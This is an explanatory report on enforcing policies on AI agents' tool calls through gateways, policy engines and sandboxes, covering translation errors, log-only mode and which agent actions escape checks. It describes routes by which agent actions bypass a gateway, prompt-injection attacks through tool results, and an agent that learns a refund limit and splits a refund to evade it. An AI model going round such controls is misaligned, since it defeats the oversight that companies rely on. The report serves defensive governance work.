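Microsoft expects developers using its toolkit to keep the rules in files alongside their code, so they can test each change and use the version history to see who made it. But Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review of the software, points out that changing a policy means editing YAML, running tests and deploying, so compliance and legal staff depend on engineers. Changes can also be too easy, because a developer under pressure to fix a failing agent can simply raise its limit.

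AWS customers can also define policies in program code, using a library that is still experimental. In one of AWS's examples, the code names a single client, but the Cedar policy printed underneath applies to any caller with an OAuth token. Reviewers should therefore read the generated rule as well as the code.

A tool's owner can change what a rule does without editing the rule. For example, switching the refund tool from dollars to cents would cut every limit on the amount to a hundredth of its value. Snap requires approval from both the tool's owner and the agent team before an agent gets a destructive tool.

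Business staff can write rules in English. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* describes its translation service as suitable for "both technical and non-technical users". (Google's semantic governance skips the translation and leaves the English for a model to interpret at each call.)

Vendors offer ready-made rules. PolicyLayer publishes a file of them for an AWS tool server with 122 tools. The file allows `policy_list`, which lists a company's Cedar policies, without conditions because the tool only reads data. But an agent that could read those policies might learn, for example, that the refund limit is $500 and split a larger refund into pieces. A vendor can't know whether a customer minds this, so somebody at the customer's company has to review the file before using it.

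Whether one author can overrule another depends partly on how the engine combines rules. In Cedar, no permit can override a forbid, so the security team can write its limits as forbids and let other teams write permits, provided those teams can't delete the forbids. By default, Microsoft's toolkit lets a team that sets its own priorities override a company-wide limit. AWS says its engine denies every call if a customer-supplied encryption key becomes inaccessible. Whoever controls that key can therefore stop every agent without editing any rule.

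### From English to Cedar

Suppose the retailer's operations manager types, "Allow the user refund-agent to process refunds when the amount is less than $500." The retailer needs a gateway and a policy engine first, because the translation uses the gateway's tool list. AWS then takes the sentence through these steps:

1. A language model drafts one or more Cedar policies.
2. The schema check rejects any draft that refers to a tool or field that doesn't exist.
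3. A program called Cedar Analysis turns each remaining draft into a logical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain an impossible condition.
4. If either check finds an error, the model uses the result to correct the draft.
5. The manager reviews the candidates and the findings, and creates policies from the ones that are right.

The drafts expire after a week, but a policy created from one is permanent. The model is not involved in enforcement. AWS reports that feedback from the checks significantly improves the drafts' accuracy, but gives no figure.

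The sentence has to be precise. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against "Allow processing refunds under $500", which doesn't specify who may process them, and against limits such as "reasonable". It also warns about mixing "and" with "or". If the manager writes "Allow refunds for gold or platinum customers and faulty items", a gold customer with a working coffee machine gets a refund under only one of the two possible readings.

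The service can now translate whole documents, and it writes the results in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier calls. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it first splits the document into separate rules and sets aside those that the engine can't enforce. AWS's examples come from a bank:

| Written rule | Why the service sets it aside |
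|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | It doesn't describe a particular action |
| Remove Social Security numbers before storing a note | The engine can only permit or deny a call, not edit it |
| Deny wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar |
| Allow ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions | The engine's history covers one session |

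Someone still has to enforce the rejected rules another way, for instance in the payment system, or the bank's policy document will describe controls that don't exist. The service returns these rules in a separate list, which makes them hard to overlook, and puts each translated rule next to the sentence it came from.

### Errors that automated reasoning can find

One of AWS's examples is a permit for refunds to gold and platinum customers. Shortened, its condition reads:

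```cedar
when {
  principal.hasTag("tier") &&
  principal.getTag("tier") == "Gold" &&
  principal.getTag("tier") == "Platinum"
}
```

The rule is valid Cedar and uses real fields, so it passes the schema check. But the second line requires the customer's tier to be gold and the third requires it to be platinum, so the permit never matches. If it is the only permit for refunds, nobody can get a refund. Cedar Analysis finds this by proving that no request can satisfy the formula, without trying any customers.

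The author meant "or" (`||`), and the correction also needs parentheses:

```cedar
when {
  principal.hasTag("tier") &&
  (principal.getTag("tier") == "Gold" ||
   principal.getTag("tier") == "Platinum")
}
```

Cedar evaluates "and" before "or", so without the parentheses the first line would check that the tag exists only for the gold test.

The analysis also finds conditions that are always true, such as a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which applies to every order. It can also compare rules with each other. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they block every gold refund because the second forbids everything the first permits.

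An edit can be harder to judge than a new rule. AWS describes a bulk discount for orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and exceeds 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter. Let *q* be the number of items and *L* the statement that the order includes a limited-edition product. The discount applies when:

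- before the edit: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- after the edit: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

| Limited-edition order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 73 items | No discount | Discount |
| 250 items | No discount | No discount |

The extra condition narrows the exception, which widens the permit. Limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now qualify for a discount. Cedar Analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds. It can't determine whether anyone intended the change. The comparison is available as an open-source command-line tool, so a company that keeps its rules with its code could run it on every proposed change and ask for a second approval whenever a rule becomes more permissive.

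AWS lets authors turn this analysis off with the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which leaves only the schema check. When the analysis does run, AWS first replies that it is creating the policy, and a rejection appears only when somebody checks the status later. A script that stops at the first reply could report success for a forbid rule that doesn't exist. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis can't handle rules that depend on earlier calls.

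### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

A proof can show that a rule sometimes matches, or that it never conflicts with another rule, but not that the limit should have been $500. AWS acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and leaves that judgment to the owner of the document.

AWS's own translations show how easily the meaning can shift. The bank's document forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that account in the last 15 minutes. The service turned this prohibition into a permit that allows transfers after a successful verification. That works if it is the only permit for transfers. If the bank later adds a permit for transfers below $100, callers can make small transfers without verification, because a request needs to match only one permit. A forbid rule with an exception for verified callers would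 have kept the requirement in force.

In the same example, the agent has to call `verify_identity` before it can make a transfer, but none of the printed policies permits that call. If they were the bank's complete set, default deny would block the verification and therefore every transfer. AWS warns elsewhere that an earlier action needs its own permit if a temporal policy relies on it. The schema check wouldn't catch the missing permit, because every name in the transfer rule is correct.

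### NOMOS and the frequency of translation errors

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often a model's translations go wrong in ways like these. Their program turns a written policy into rules that a gate applies to each tool call without using a model. A person first writes a fixed list of conditions that the rules may use, such as "the user has confirmed". A model then reads the policy five times and proposes rules that either forbid a call under some condition or require a condition to be met before the call. Ordinary code checks the proposals against the tool list, repairs or rejects defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five readings produced.

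One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Other proposed rules required the user's confirmation just to look up a flight, or checked a field that the tool didn't have.

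Yu and colleagues tested the result on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service simulation. The agent used a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B, which also wrote the rules. The researchers measured violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand.

| Measure | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the model proposed | 79 | 53 |
| Proposals with structural defects | 29 | 7 |
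| Rules enforced, after merging duplicates | 10 | 5 |
| Violations among calls that change data, without the gate | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Violations among calls that change data, with the gate | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, without the gate | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed, with the gate | 47.6% | 50.2% |

When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for a second batch of proposed rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also proposed defective rules, so a better translator doesn't remove the need for checks.

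The size of the improvement depends partly on how one reads the policy. Most of the agent's violations were changes made without the user's confirmation, and the researchers required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with it are 2.6% and 5.3%. The airline agent also made about a third as many changes with the gate as without it. The number of tasks completed on a single attempt did not differ by a statistically significant amount in either domain, though the airline agent became more consistent over repeated attempts.

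To look for wrongly blocked calls, the researchers replayed conversations in which the agent had succeeded without the gate. They then examined 109 calls that the gate would have refused. Four of these refusals were clear mistakes. The policy bars changes to basic-economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the compiled rule blocked both. Another 48 refusals were wrong only if one confirmation can cover several changes. The share of wrong refusals in this sample is therefore between 4% and 48%, depending on what the airline and the shop meant by "confirm". The hand-written rules contained the same cabin mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed it.

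The gate reduced task success much more in some tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks through tool results. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. With the gate, attacks succeeded in at most 3.6% of cases in any area. On tasks without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, but from 90.5% to 14.3% in the Slack workspace. The Slack rules mostly allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and addresses that the user had named. Many legitimate requests require the agent to find these by reading messages, but attackers also use messages to supply them.

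A missing rule is harder to detect than a faulty one. The model found rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke two clauses that had never become rules. One of these clauses restricts where the agent may send a refund. Checks on the finished rules can't find such gaps, so somebody has to go through the policy document and mark which sentences have a rule.

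Replaying old conversations caught one mistake that the structural checks missed. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

### Log-only mode

AWS customers can make a similar comparison on live traffic in log-only mode, where the gateway forwards even the calls that the engine would deny. A company can put the whole engine in this mode or, according to AWS, a single policy. The retailer could keep enforcing its $1,000 limit while testing a $500 limit on the same refunds. Rules that depend on earlier calls can also run in log-only mode.

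Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested LOG_ONLY mode during the preview with a $1,000 refund limit. Refunds of $500 and $2,000 both went through. They looked the same in the gateway's ordinary logs, each ending with a message that the gateway had processed the request successfully. The engine's decision appeared only in the traces, step-by-step records of each request that a customer has to turn on. The trace for the $2,000 refund showed the decision "DENY" and the mode "LOG_ONLY".

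The reason in the trace was "no determining policies", meaning no rule had matched. Under default deny, this happens both when a refund exceeds the limit in a permit and when nobody has written a permit for the tool. An author who finds this message has to work out which permit should have matched and why it didn't.

A list of denials helps reviewers find calls that a rule would wrongly block, but they also need to check a sample of approvals to find calls it would wrongly allow. Neither list shows how the agent will react to a refusal, because in log-only mode it never receives one. It might explain the limit to the customer or split the refund in two. Yu and colleagues note the same limitation in their replays. A short period of enforcement on one low-risk agent would provide better evidence of how it reacts.

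The default mode depends on how a customer sets up the gateway. In AWS's experimental code library, the default is log-only, and a developer has to write `ENFORCE` to change it. The starter script that Kanno used had already turned enforcement on. Two teams at the same company could therefore follow different AWS instructions and end up with two gateways, where one blocks a $2,000 refund and the other lets it through. Google's dry run carries the same risk, so a company should check the setting on every gateway it deploys.

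The main danger of log-only mode is that a company never leaves it. Nothing breaks, customers get their refunds, and the dashboard shows a steady number of denials. A manager could easily mistake these for refunds the gateway stopped, when the retailer paid them all. Companies also have a reason to delay enforcement, since it will probably block some legitimate calls and somebody will get the blame. It helps to set an end date for the trial and name the person who will turn enforcement on. Once enforcement is on, a scheduled test can request a $2,000 refund on a dummy account and raise an alarm if the request succeeds.

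### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A company that uses several products may have to write and test the same rule several times, because each product has its own language and field names. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification tries to reduce this work with a manifest, a file that specifies which policy to apply, when to apply it and which data to give it. It defines eight points at which a check can run:

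- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when the user's input arrives and before the final answer leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

A gateway between the agent and its tools can run only the last two checks. The others need code in the harness or, for calls to the model, a gateway between the agent and the model.

Microsoft's example is an agent that must not email anyone outside the company. The manifest configures the software to run a policy before each tool call, with the call's arguments as input. The policy, written in Rego, denies the call if the recipient is external. A Python program and a Node program can load the same two files and reach the same decision. Microsoft also tests that its .NET and Rust versions agree. Under the specification, the software should fail closed if a policy or a source of evidence fails.

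This makes rules portable between programming languages and agent frameworks, but much less portable between gateways. The manifest can't turn a Cedar rule into Rego or give Google's access rules a field for the refund amount. Two programs with the same manifest can also reach different decisions if only one supplies the agent's earlier calls.

Most of the adoption that Microsoft describes is its own. The next version of its Agent Governance Toolkit will use the specification for its policies, and adapters connect it to Microsoft's agent framework. CrewAI, which makes another popular framework, has publicly endorsed the specification and wants guardrails that are "not tied to any single vendor", but it hasn't committed to building the specification into its product by endorsing it. Microsoft still controls the project. It had planned to hand the toolkit to an independent foundation but had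 not done so when Rubinlake reviewed it. The example manifest is marked 0.3.1-beta, so a company that adopts the format now should expect to revise its files as the specification changes.

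## Which actions the gateway never sees

Suppose the retailer's accountants have an old script that sends refunds straight to the payment company, and a developer lets the agent run it. Those refunds bypass the gateway, so the policy engine never checks them against the $500 limit. The gateway's log doesn't record them either, so someone who reads only that log will find nothing wrong.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a shared control layer for agents. It states that the layer's enforcement is comprehensive only if all access that matters to a policy passes through the layer, including access to data, outside services and other agents.

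Coverage, the share of an agent's actions that pass a point where a policy can apply, depends on the agent as well as the gateway. If the refund agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 990 of them are tool calls through the gateway, its coverage is 99%. A coding agent behind the same gateway might make only 100 tool calls, and the other 900 actions would be editing files and running programs on its own machine. Its coverage would be 10%.

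### Tools outside Microsoft Foundry's gateway

The Foundry gateway, which is in preview, covers only MCP tools that somebody creates in the Foundry portal after connecting the gateway. Microsoft documents several kinds of tool that don't go through it:

- MCP tools that a developer adds in code
- MCP tools with managed OAuth, where the customer doesn't register its own login application
- tools that call a web API from an OpenAPI description, a standard format for documenting such APIs
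- Foundry's own tools, such as the one for SharePoint
- tools that existed before the company connected the gateway

The gateway doesn't route MCP tools that developers add in code or that use managed OAuth, although Microsoft lists routing for "all new MCP tools" among the gateway's benefits. If the retailer connects its refund service through OpenAPI, none of the gateway's rules apply to it, not even the limit on calls per minute.

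The gateway also keeps no tool traces. API Management can record that a call took place and whether a rate limit blocked it, but Microsoft refers customers to the tool server's logs for details of the call. After a disputed refund, the retailer would have to check those logs.

Microsoft's *ADR 0026* (2026), a design proposal from the Agent Governance Toolkit project, explains why the gateway misses some tool calls. When a Foundry agent consists of little more than a prompt, Foundry's own servers make its tool calls. Those calls don't naturally cross the gateway that carries the agent's requests to its model. *ADR 0026* proposes giving Foundry the gateway's address in place of the tool server's, which the portal does for eligible tools. The gateway would then get a decision on each call from a small program, an Azure Function.

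That would close the gap in routing, but a refund limit would need more work. To protect private data, the gateway by default sends the function a fingerprint of the arguments, not the arguments themselves. A fingerprint of 450 doesn't show that the amount is below 500, so the retailer would have to choose to send the full text. The function can also make the gateway reuse a decision for identical requests, which saves time, but a function keeping a running total would then miss the repeated refunds.

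Foundry also has guardrails that don't depend on the gateway. Microsoft's *Discovery to Execution* (2026) describes guardrails for toolboxes, the collections from which Foundry agents get their tools. These guardrails can block calls that expose sensitive data, trigger unsafe content or drift from the task. Microsoft's sample code adds an MCP server to a toolbox, so the guardrails may well cover some of the tools that the gateway leaves out. However, they are meant for general problems, and Microsoft doesn't mention limits on amounts.

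### Agents and traffic outside Google's gateway

Google Cloud used to require customers to register every agent, tool server and other destination. It now only recommends this, and an administrator can instead write an access rule for the destination's web address. Default deny still applies either way.

The new option is convenient but less precise. Google's controls for individual tools depend on the register, so an agent with access to an unregistered refund server can probably use every tool on it, from order lookups to refunds. Google registers its own MCP servers automatically, but the retailer has to register its refund server by hand.

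Access rules can use a tool's name only if the traffic is MCP. The gateway accepts any HTTP-based traffic, but if the refund tool is an ordinary web API, the rules can't use a tool name to distinguish a refund from a lookup.

In outbound mode, the Google-run gateway covers only agents that Google hosts, so it misses calls to the same refund tool from an agent on an employee's laptop.

The hosted runtime has exceptions too. Google Cloud can't attach the gateway to agents created before 29 April 2026, so customers have to redeploy them. For inbound traffic, the gateway governs only two of the methods for calling an agent. For the others, Google suggests calling Model Armor from the application's own code, which leaves the check to the developer.

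An agent that uses the gateway also can't use Google's threat-detection service for hosted agents. A company may therefore lose monitoring of the agent's other activity in the runtime in exchange for control over its network traffic, and should compare the gateway with the detection service before switching.

Gemini Enterprise handles existing agents better than Foundry does. According to Google Cloud's *Route Gemini Enterprise traffic through Agent Gateway*, attaching a gateway immediately redirects all the app's existing agent traffic. Under default deny, this could also stop agents that nobody has written permissions for, so starting in dry run is sensible.

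### Local tool servers

A harness and a local tool server exchange messages inside one machine, so a gateway elsewhere on the network doesn't receive them. Some gateways can proxy local servers, but someone has to configure them to do so.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) classifies existing products by the traffic they cover. It lists twelve gateways that handle tool servers over HTTP, not counting Microsoft's Foundry and Agent 365. Only four of the twelve also appear in a configuration that covers local servers: agentgateway, Bifrost, LiteLLM and the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Docker MCP Gateway and a research system called ClawSentry also cover local servers. IBM's ContextForge appears only among the HTTP gateways. Most of these classifications are based on documentation, so a buyer should test the product with a local server.

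### Fifteen paths and eight places for a check

guardscope is also a way to measure coverage. Toyoda and colleagues examined how actions take effect in real harnesses and identified 15 paths. One is a tool call over HTTP, and two are calls to local tool servers. The others include work inside the harness's own process, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, tasks for other agents and jobs that run later. The researchers drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, and it may not be complete.

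They then considered eight placements for a check, from no check to one in the operating system's kernel, the core software through which programs open files, start other programs and use the network. A path counts as checked if it crosses the point where the policy applies, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the setup | Missed |
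|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's program | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
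| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. The share of actions it misses depends on the agent, because agents use some paths far more than others. The refund agent might use almost nothing but HTTP tool calls. The missed paths matter much more for a coding agent.

The numbers in the table come from the researchers' analysis of each path. To test the analysis, they ran an experiment with these steps:

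1. A program replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
2. Before the measurement starts, the program sends one action that the policy must deny. The run continues only if the control denies it and logs the denial.
3. During the run, the control logs its decisions, and a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel.
4. Software compares the two records to find actions that took effect without a decision.

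The sensor is essential because a control can't log an action that never reached it. The step with the forbidden action is also useful, because the results would look worse than they should if the control had started but wasn't yet enforcing its policy.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, one type of call to local servers, operations the harness carries out directly, and direct network connections. Results for the other 11 paths, including every "depends on the setup" entry, come only from analysis.

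For the gateway and harness placements, the runs matched the analysis. With Microsoft's toolkit as a plain gateway, only the HTTP tool calls produced decisions. Blocking other outbound traffic stopped both direct network actions, as the kernel records confirmed. Putting local servers behind the gateway added decisions on calls to those servers. A second harness gave the same counts for the plain gateway, which suggests placement matters more than the choice of harness.

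An action can count as "checked" even if the gateway made the wrong decision, because guardscope doesn't test the quality of the rules. A gateway with a limit of $50,000 instead of $500 would get the same score.

### Details at the gateway, coverage in the kernel

A control in the kernel covers the most paths in the table, but it records much less about each action. For a refund call, a gateway can read the tool's name and the $450 amount. The kernel control might record only that a certain program opened a connection to the refund server's address. It can't apply a $500 limit without the amount, and its record doesn't show which tool or session the connection belongs to. It also records activity by unrelated programs on the same machine.

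The 13 paths are also an upper limit. ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the experiment, checked only 7 of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action because it had no suitable monitoring point for them. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested. Because it must run on the same machine as the agent, a company that uses a hosted agent service may not be able to install it.

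The harness's permissions combined with a gateway checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. The two approaches together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't run them at the same time.

Five of the 15 paths, including jobs that run later and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness, avoid every check outside the kernel. A company is still better protected with both harness permissions and a block on outbound traffic than with only one of them. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, the permissions check some programs that a gateway misses, and the block prevents direct connections that the permissions miss. The researchers conclude from the five paths that combining controls outside the kernel adds detail but no coverage, which is true of those paths but too pessimistic overall.

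*Governed MCP* (2026) puts the gateway in the kernel to get both detail and coverage. Agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and can reach the machine's services only through the gateway, which can read each tool call in full. The gateway applies six checks in a fixed order. One compares the agent's level of trust with the minimum for the tool, so an agent of unknown origin can't run system commands whatever arguments it sends. This is a research design on its own operating system, so a company can't simply add it to existing agents. The gateway runs with full kernel privileges, so a flaw in it could expose the whole machine.

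### Blocking other outbound traffic

The most direct remedy is a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. A developer who forgets to route a tool through the gateway then gets an error instead of an unchecked connection.

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (20 May 2026), similarly advises companies to send outside connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods, or to use software that prevents data leaks. The guidance applies to any agent that uses MCP, whichever gateway the company has.

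A block on direct traffic prevents only one of guardscope's 15 paths outright. It doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file on its own machine. It can also block legitimate work, since agents need to reach their model, their logging service and often other systems. If the company adds exceptions for those services, it has to route them through the gateway too or accept that the policies won't cover them.

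Google's gateway now works with VPC Service Controls, which restrict the movement of data out of a company's cloud projects. Google previously listed this combination as unsupported. The restrictions apply only if the company routes the gateway's traffic through its private network. Google's tutorial on this setup, *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network*, includes checking outbound traffic in both the gateway's logs and the firewall's.

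The retailer could make a similar comparison with its refunds. If the payment company's records show 200 refunds by the agent in a day and the gateway's log shows 185 successful ones, somebody should find out where the other 15 came from. This check finds a problem only after the money has gone, but it needs no special software and catches routes around the gateway that nobody thought to test.

### Requiring every agent to use an approved gateway

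Google's organization-wide constraints can stop a developer from leaving the gateway out. In Google Cloud's example for hosted agents, a constraint rejects an agent unless its settings name a gateway from an approved list.

The constraint runs when somebody creates or updates an agent, so it won't stop an older agent that already runs without a gateway. It can take up to 15 minutes to start working. Google's example applies the constraint to a single project, so a company that copies the example unchanged will leave its other projects unprotected.

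Google's example constraint for Gemini Enterprise rejects any app that has a gateway, even though it appears under a heading about restricting the app to approved gateways. Google Cloud describes the constraint's purpose as strict network isolation. A company that copied it to improve the gateway's coverage would be unable to attach the gateway.

These constraints apply only to agents that Google hosts. For tool servers that employees have set up elsewhere, the NSA recommends regular network scans, which can find servers that nobody approved, that require no login or that have known flaws. Servers can change the network ports they use, so the NSA advises comparing each scan with earlier ones. A scan won't find a local server that doesn't use the network to communicate with its harness. The NSA also recommends an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, which could include such servers if the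 company checks employees' machines.

### Sandboxes for local actions

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can use, so it can restrict actions that never become tool calls. The NSA recommends a sandbox for each tool and names several systems that can provide one, including AppContainers on Windows and SELinux on Linux. It also advises companies to deny each agent process access to any files and internal networks that it doesn't need.

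Sandboxes have the same weakness as other kernel-level controls. If the refund agent needs to connect to the refund server, the sandbox has to allow the connection and can't check whether a refund is too large. The rules also have to be narrow, because a coding agent with write access to a whole project can still delete the wrong file.

The NSA advises companies to prefer a local copy of a tool server for private data, because the data is then less likely to leak, but this can make gateway coverage harder. If the server runs on an employee's machine and exchanges messages with the harness directly, most gateways won't receive the calls. The retailer could instead run the server in its own data center and connect to it over HTTP through the gateway. This keeps the data inside the company, and the gateway's rules still apply.

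The NSA is cautious about gateways. In its advice on inspecting tool output, it describes security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing. It expects them to offer partial protection at best and urges care when they handle sensitive data. This judgment predates the general release of Google's gateway and the July revision of MCP, so it may be somewhat out of date, but guardscope found later in the year that narrow coverage was still common.

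### Narrow credentials

An agent's direct calls to the refund service fail if only the gateway has the service's credential. But a copy elsewhere on the agent's machine, for example in the accountants' script, would let the agent bypass the gateway.

Some products make it hard to limit what a credential can reach. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) describes a new Azure gateway tier, in preview since August, on which a single access key works for every model and tool. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each application, but each key still reaches everything on the gateway. If the key for an order-lookup agent leaks, whoever has it can also try the refund tool. The retailer could put the refund tool on its own gateway, but would then have to manage another gateway.

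The NSA gives an example from GitHub, where a user could grant an MCP server access to all their private and public repositories at once. A malicious tool could then read private material and publish it. Separate credentials for reading private repositories and writing to public ones would have made this harder.

A credential can restrict an agent to certain services or records, but it usually can't limit the amount of a refund. The company still needs a rule at the gateway or in the refund service to set that limit.

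### Checks in the tool itself

A tool server can refuse calls that don't come from the gateway. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for a gateway that signs and logs its decisions, tool servers accept connections only from a caller that proves with a certificate that it is the gateway. An agent that finds a server's real address still can't use it. Neither the agents nor the tool servers need new code, but someone has to configure every server to require the certificate. An outside supplier may not offer that option, and the certificate check doesn't cover actions that don't involve one of those servers.

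The refund service can also apply its own rules to every request, however it arrives. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents that delegate work to each other, treats the gateway as a supplement to the service's own permission checks. The NSA recommends that tools validate every argument against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use it. A refund service that followed this advice would reject a $5,000 refund for a $450 coffee machine, even if the accountants' script sent it.

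The company then has to maintain rules in each service, which is the problem that led it to buy a gateway. It makes sense to start with actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as refunds, and to leave harmless lookups to the gateway. The service also has to identify the caller. The accountants may have good reasons to refund more than $500, and a limit meant only for the agent would also block those refunds unless the script and the agent used different credentials.
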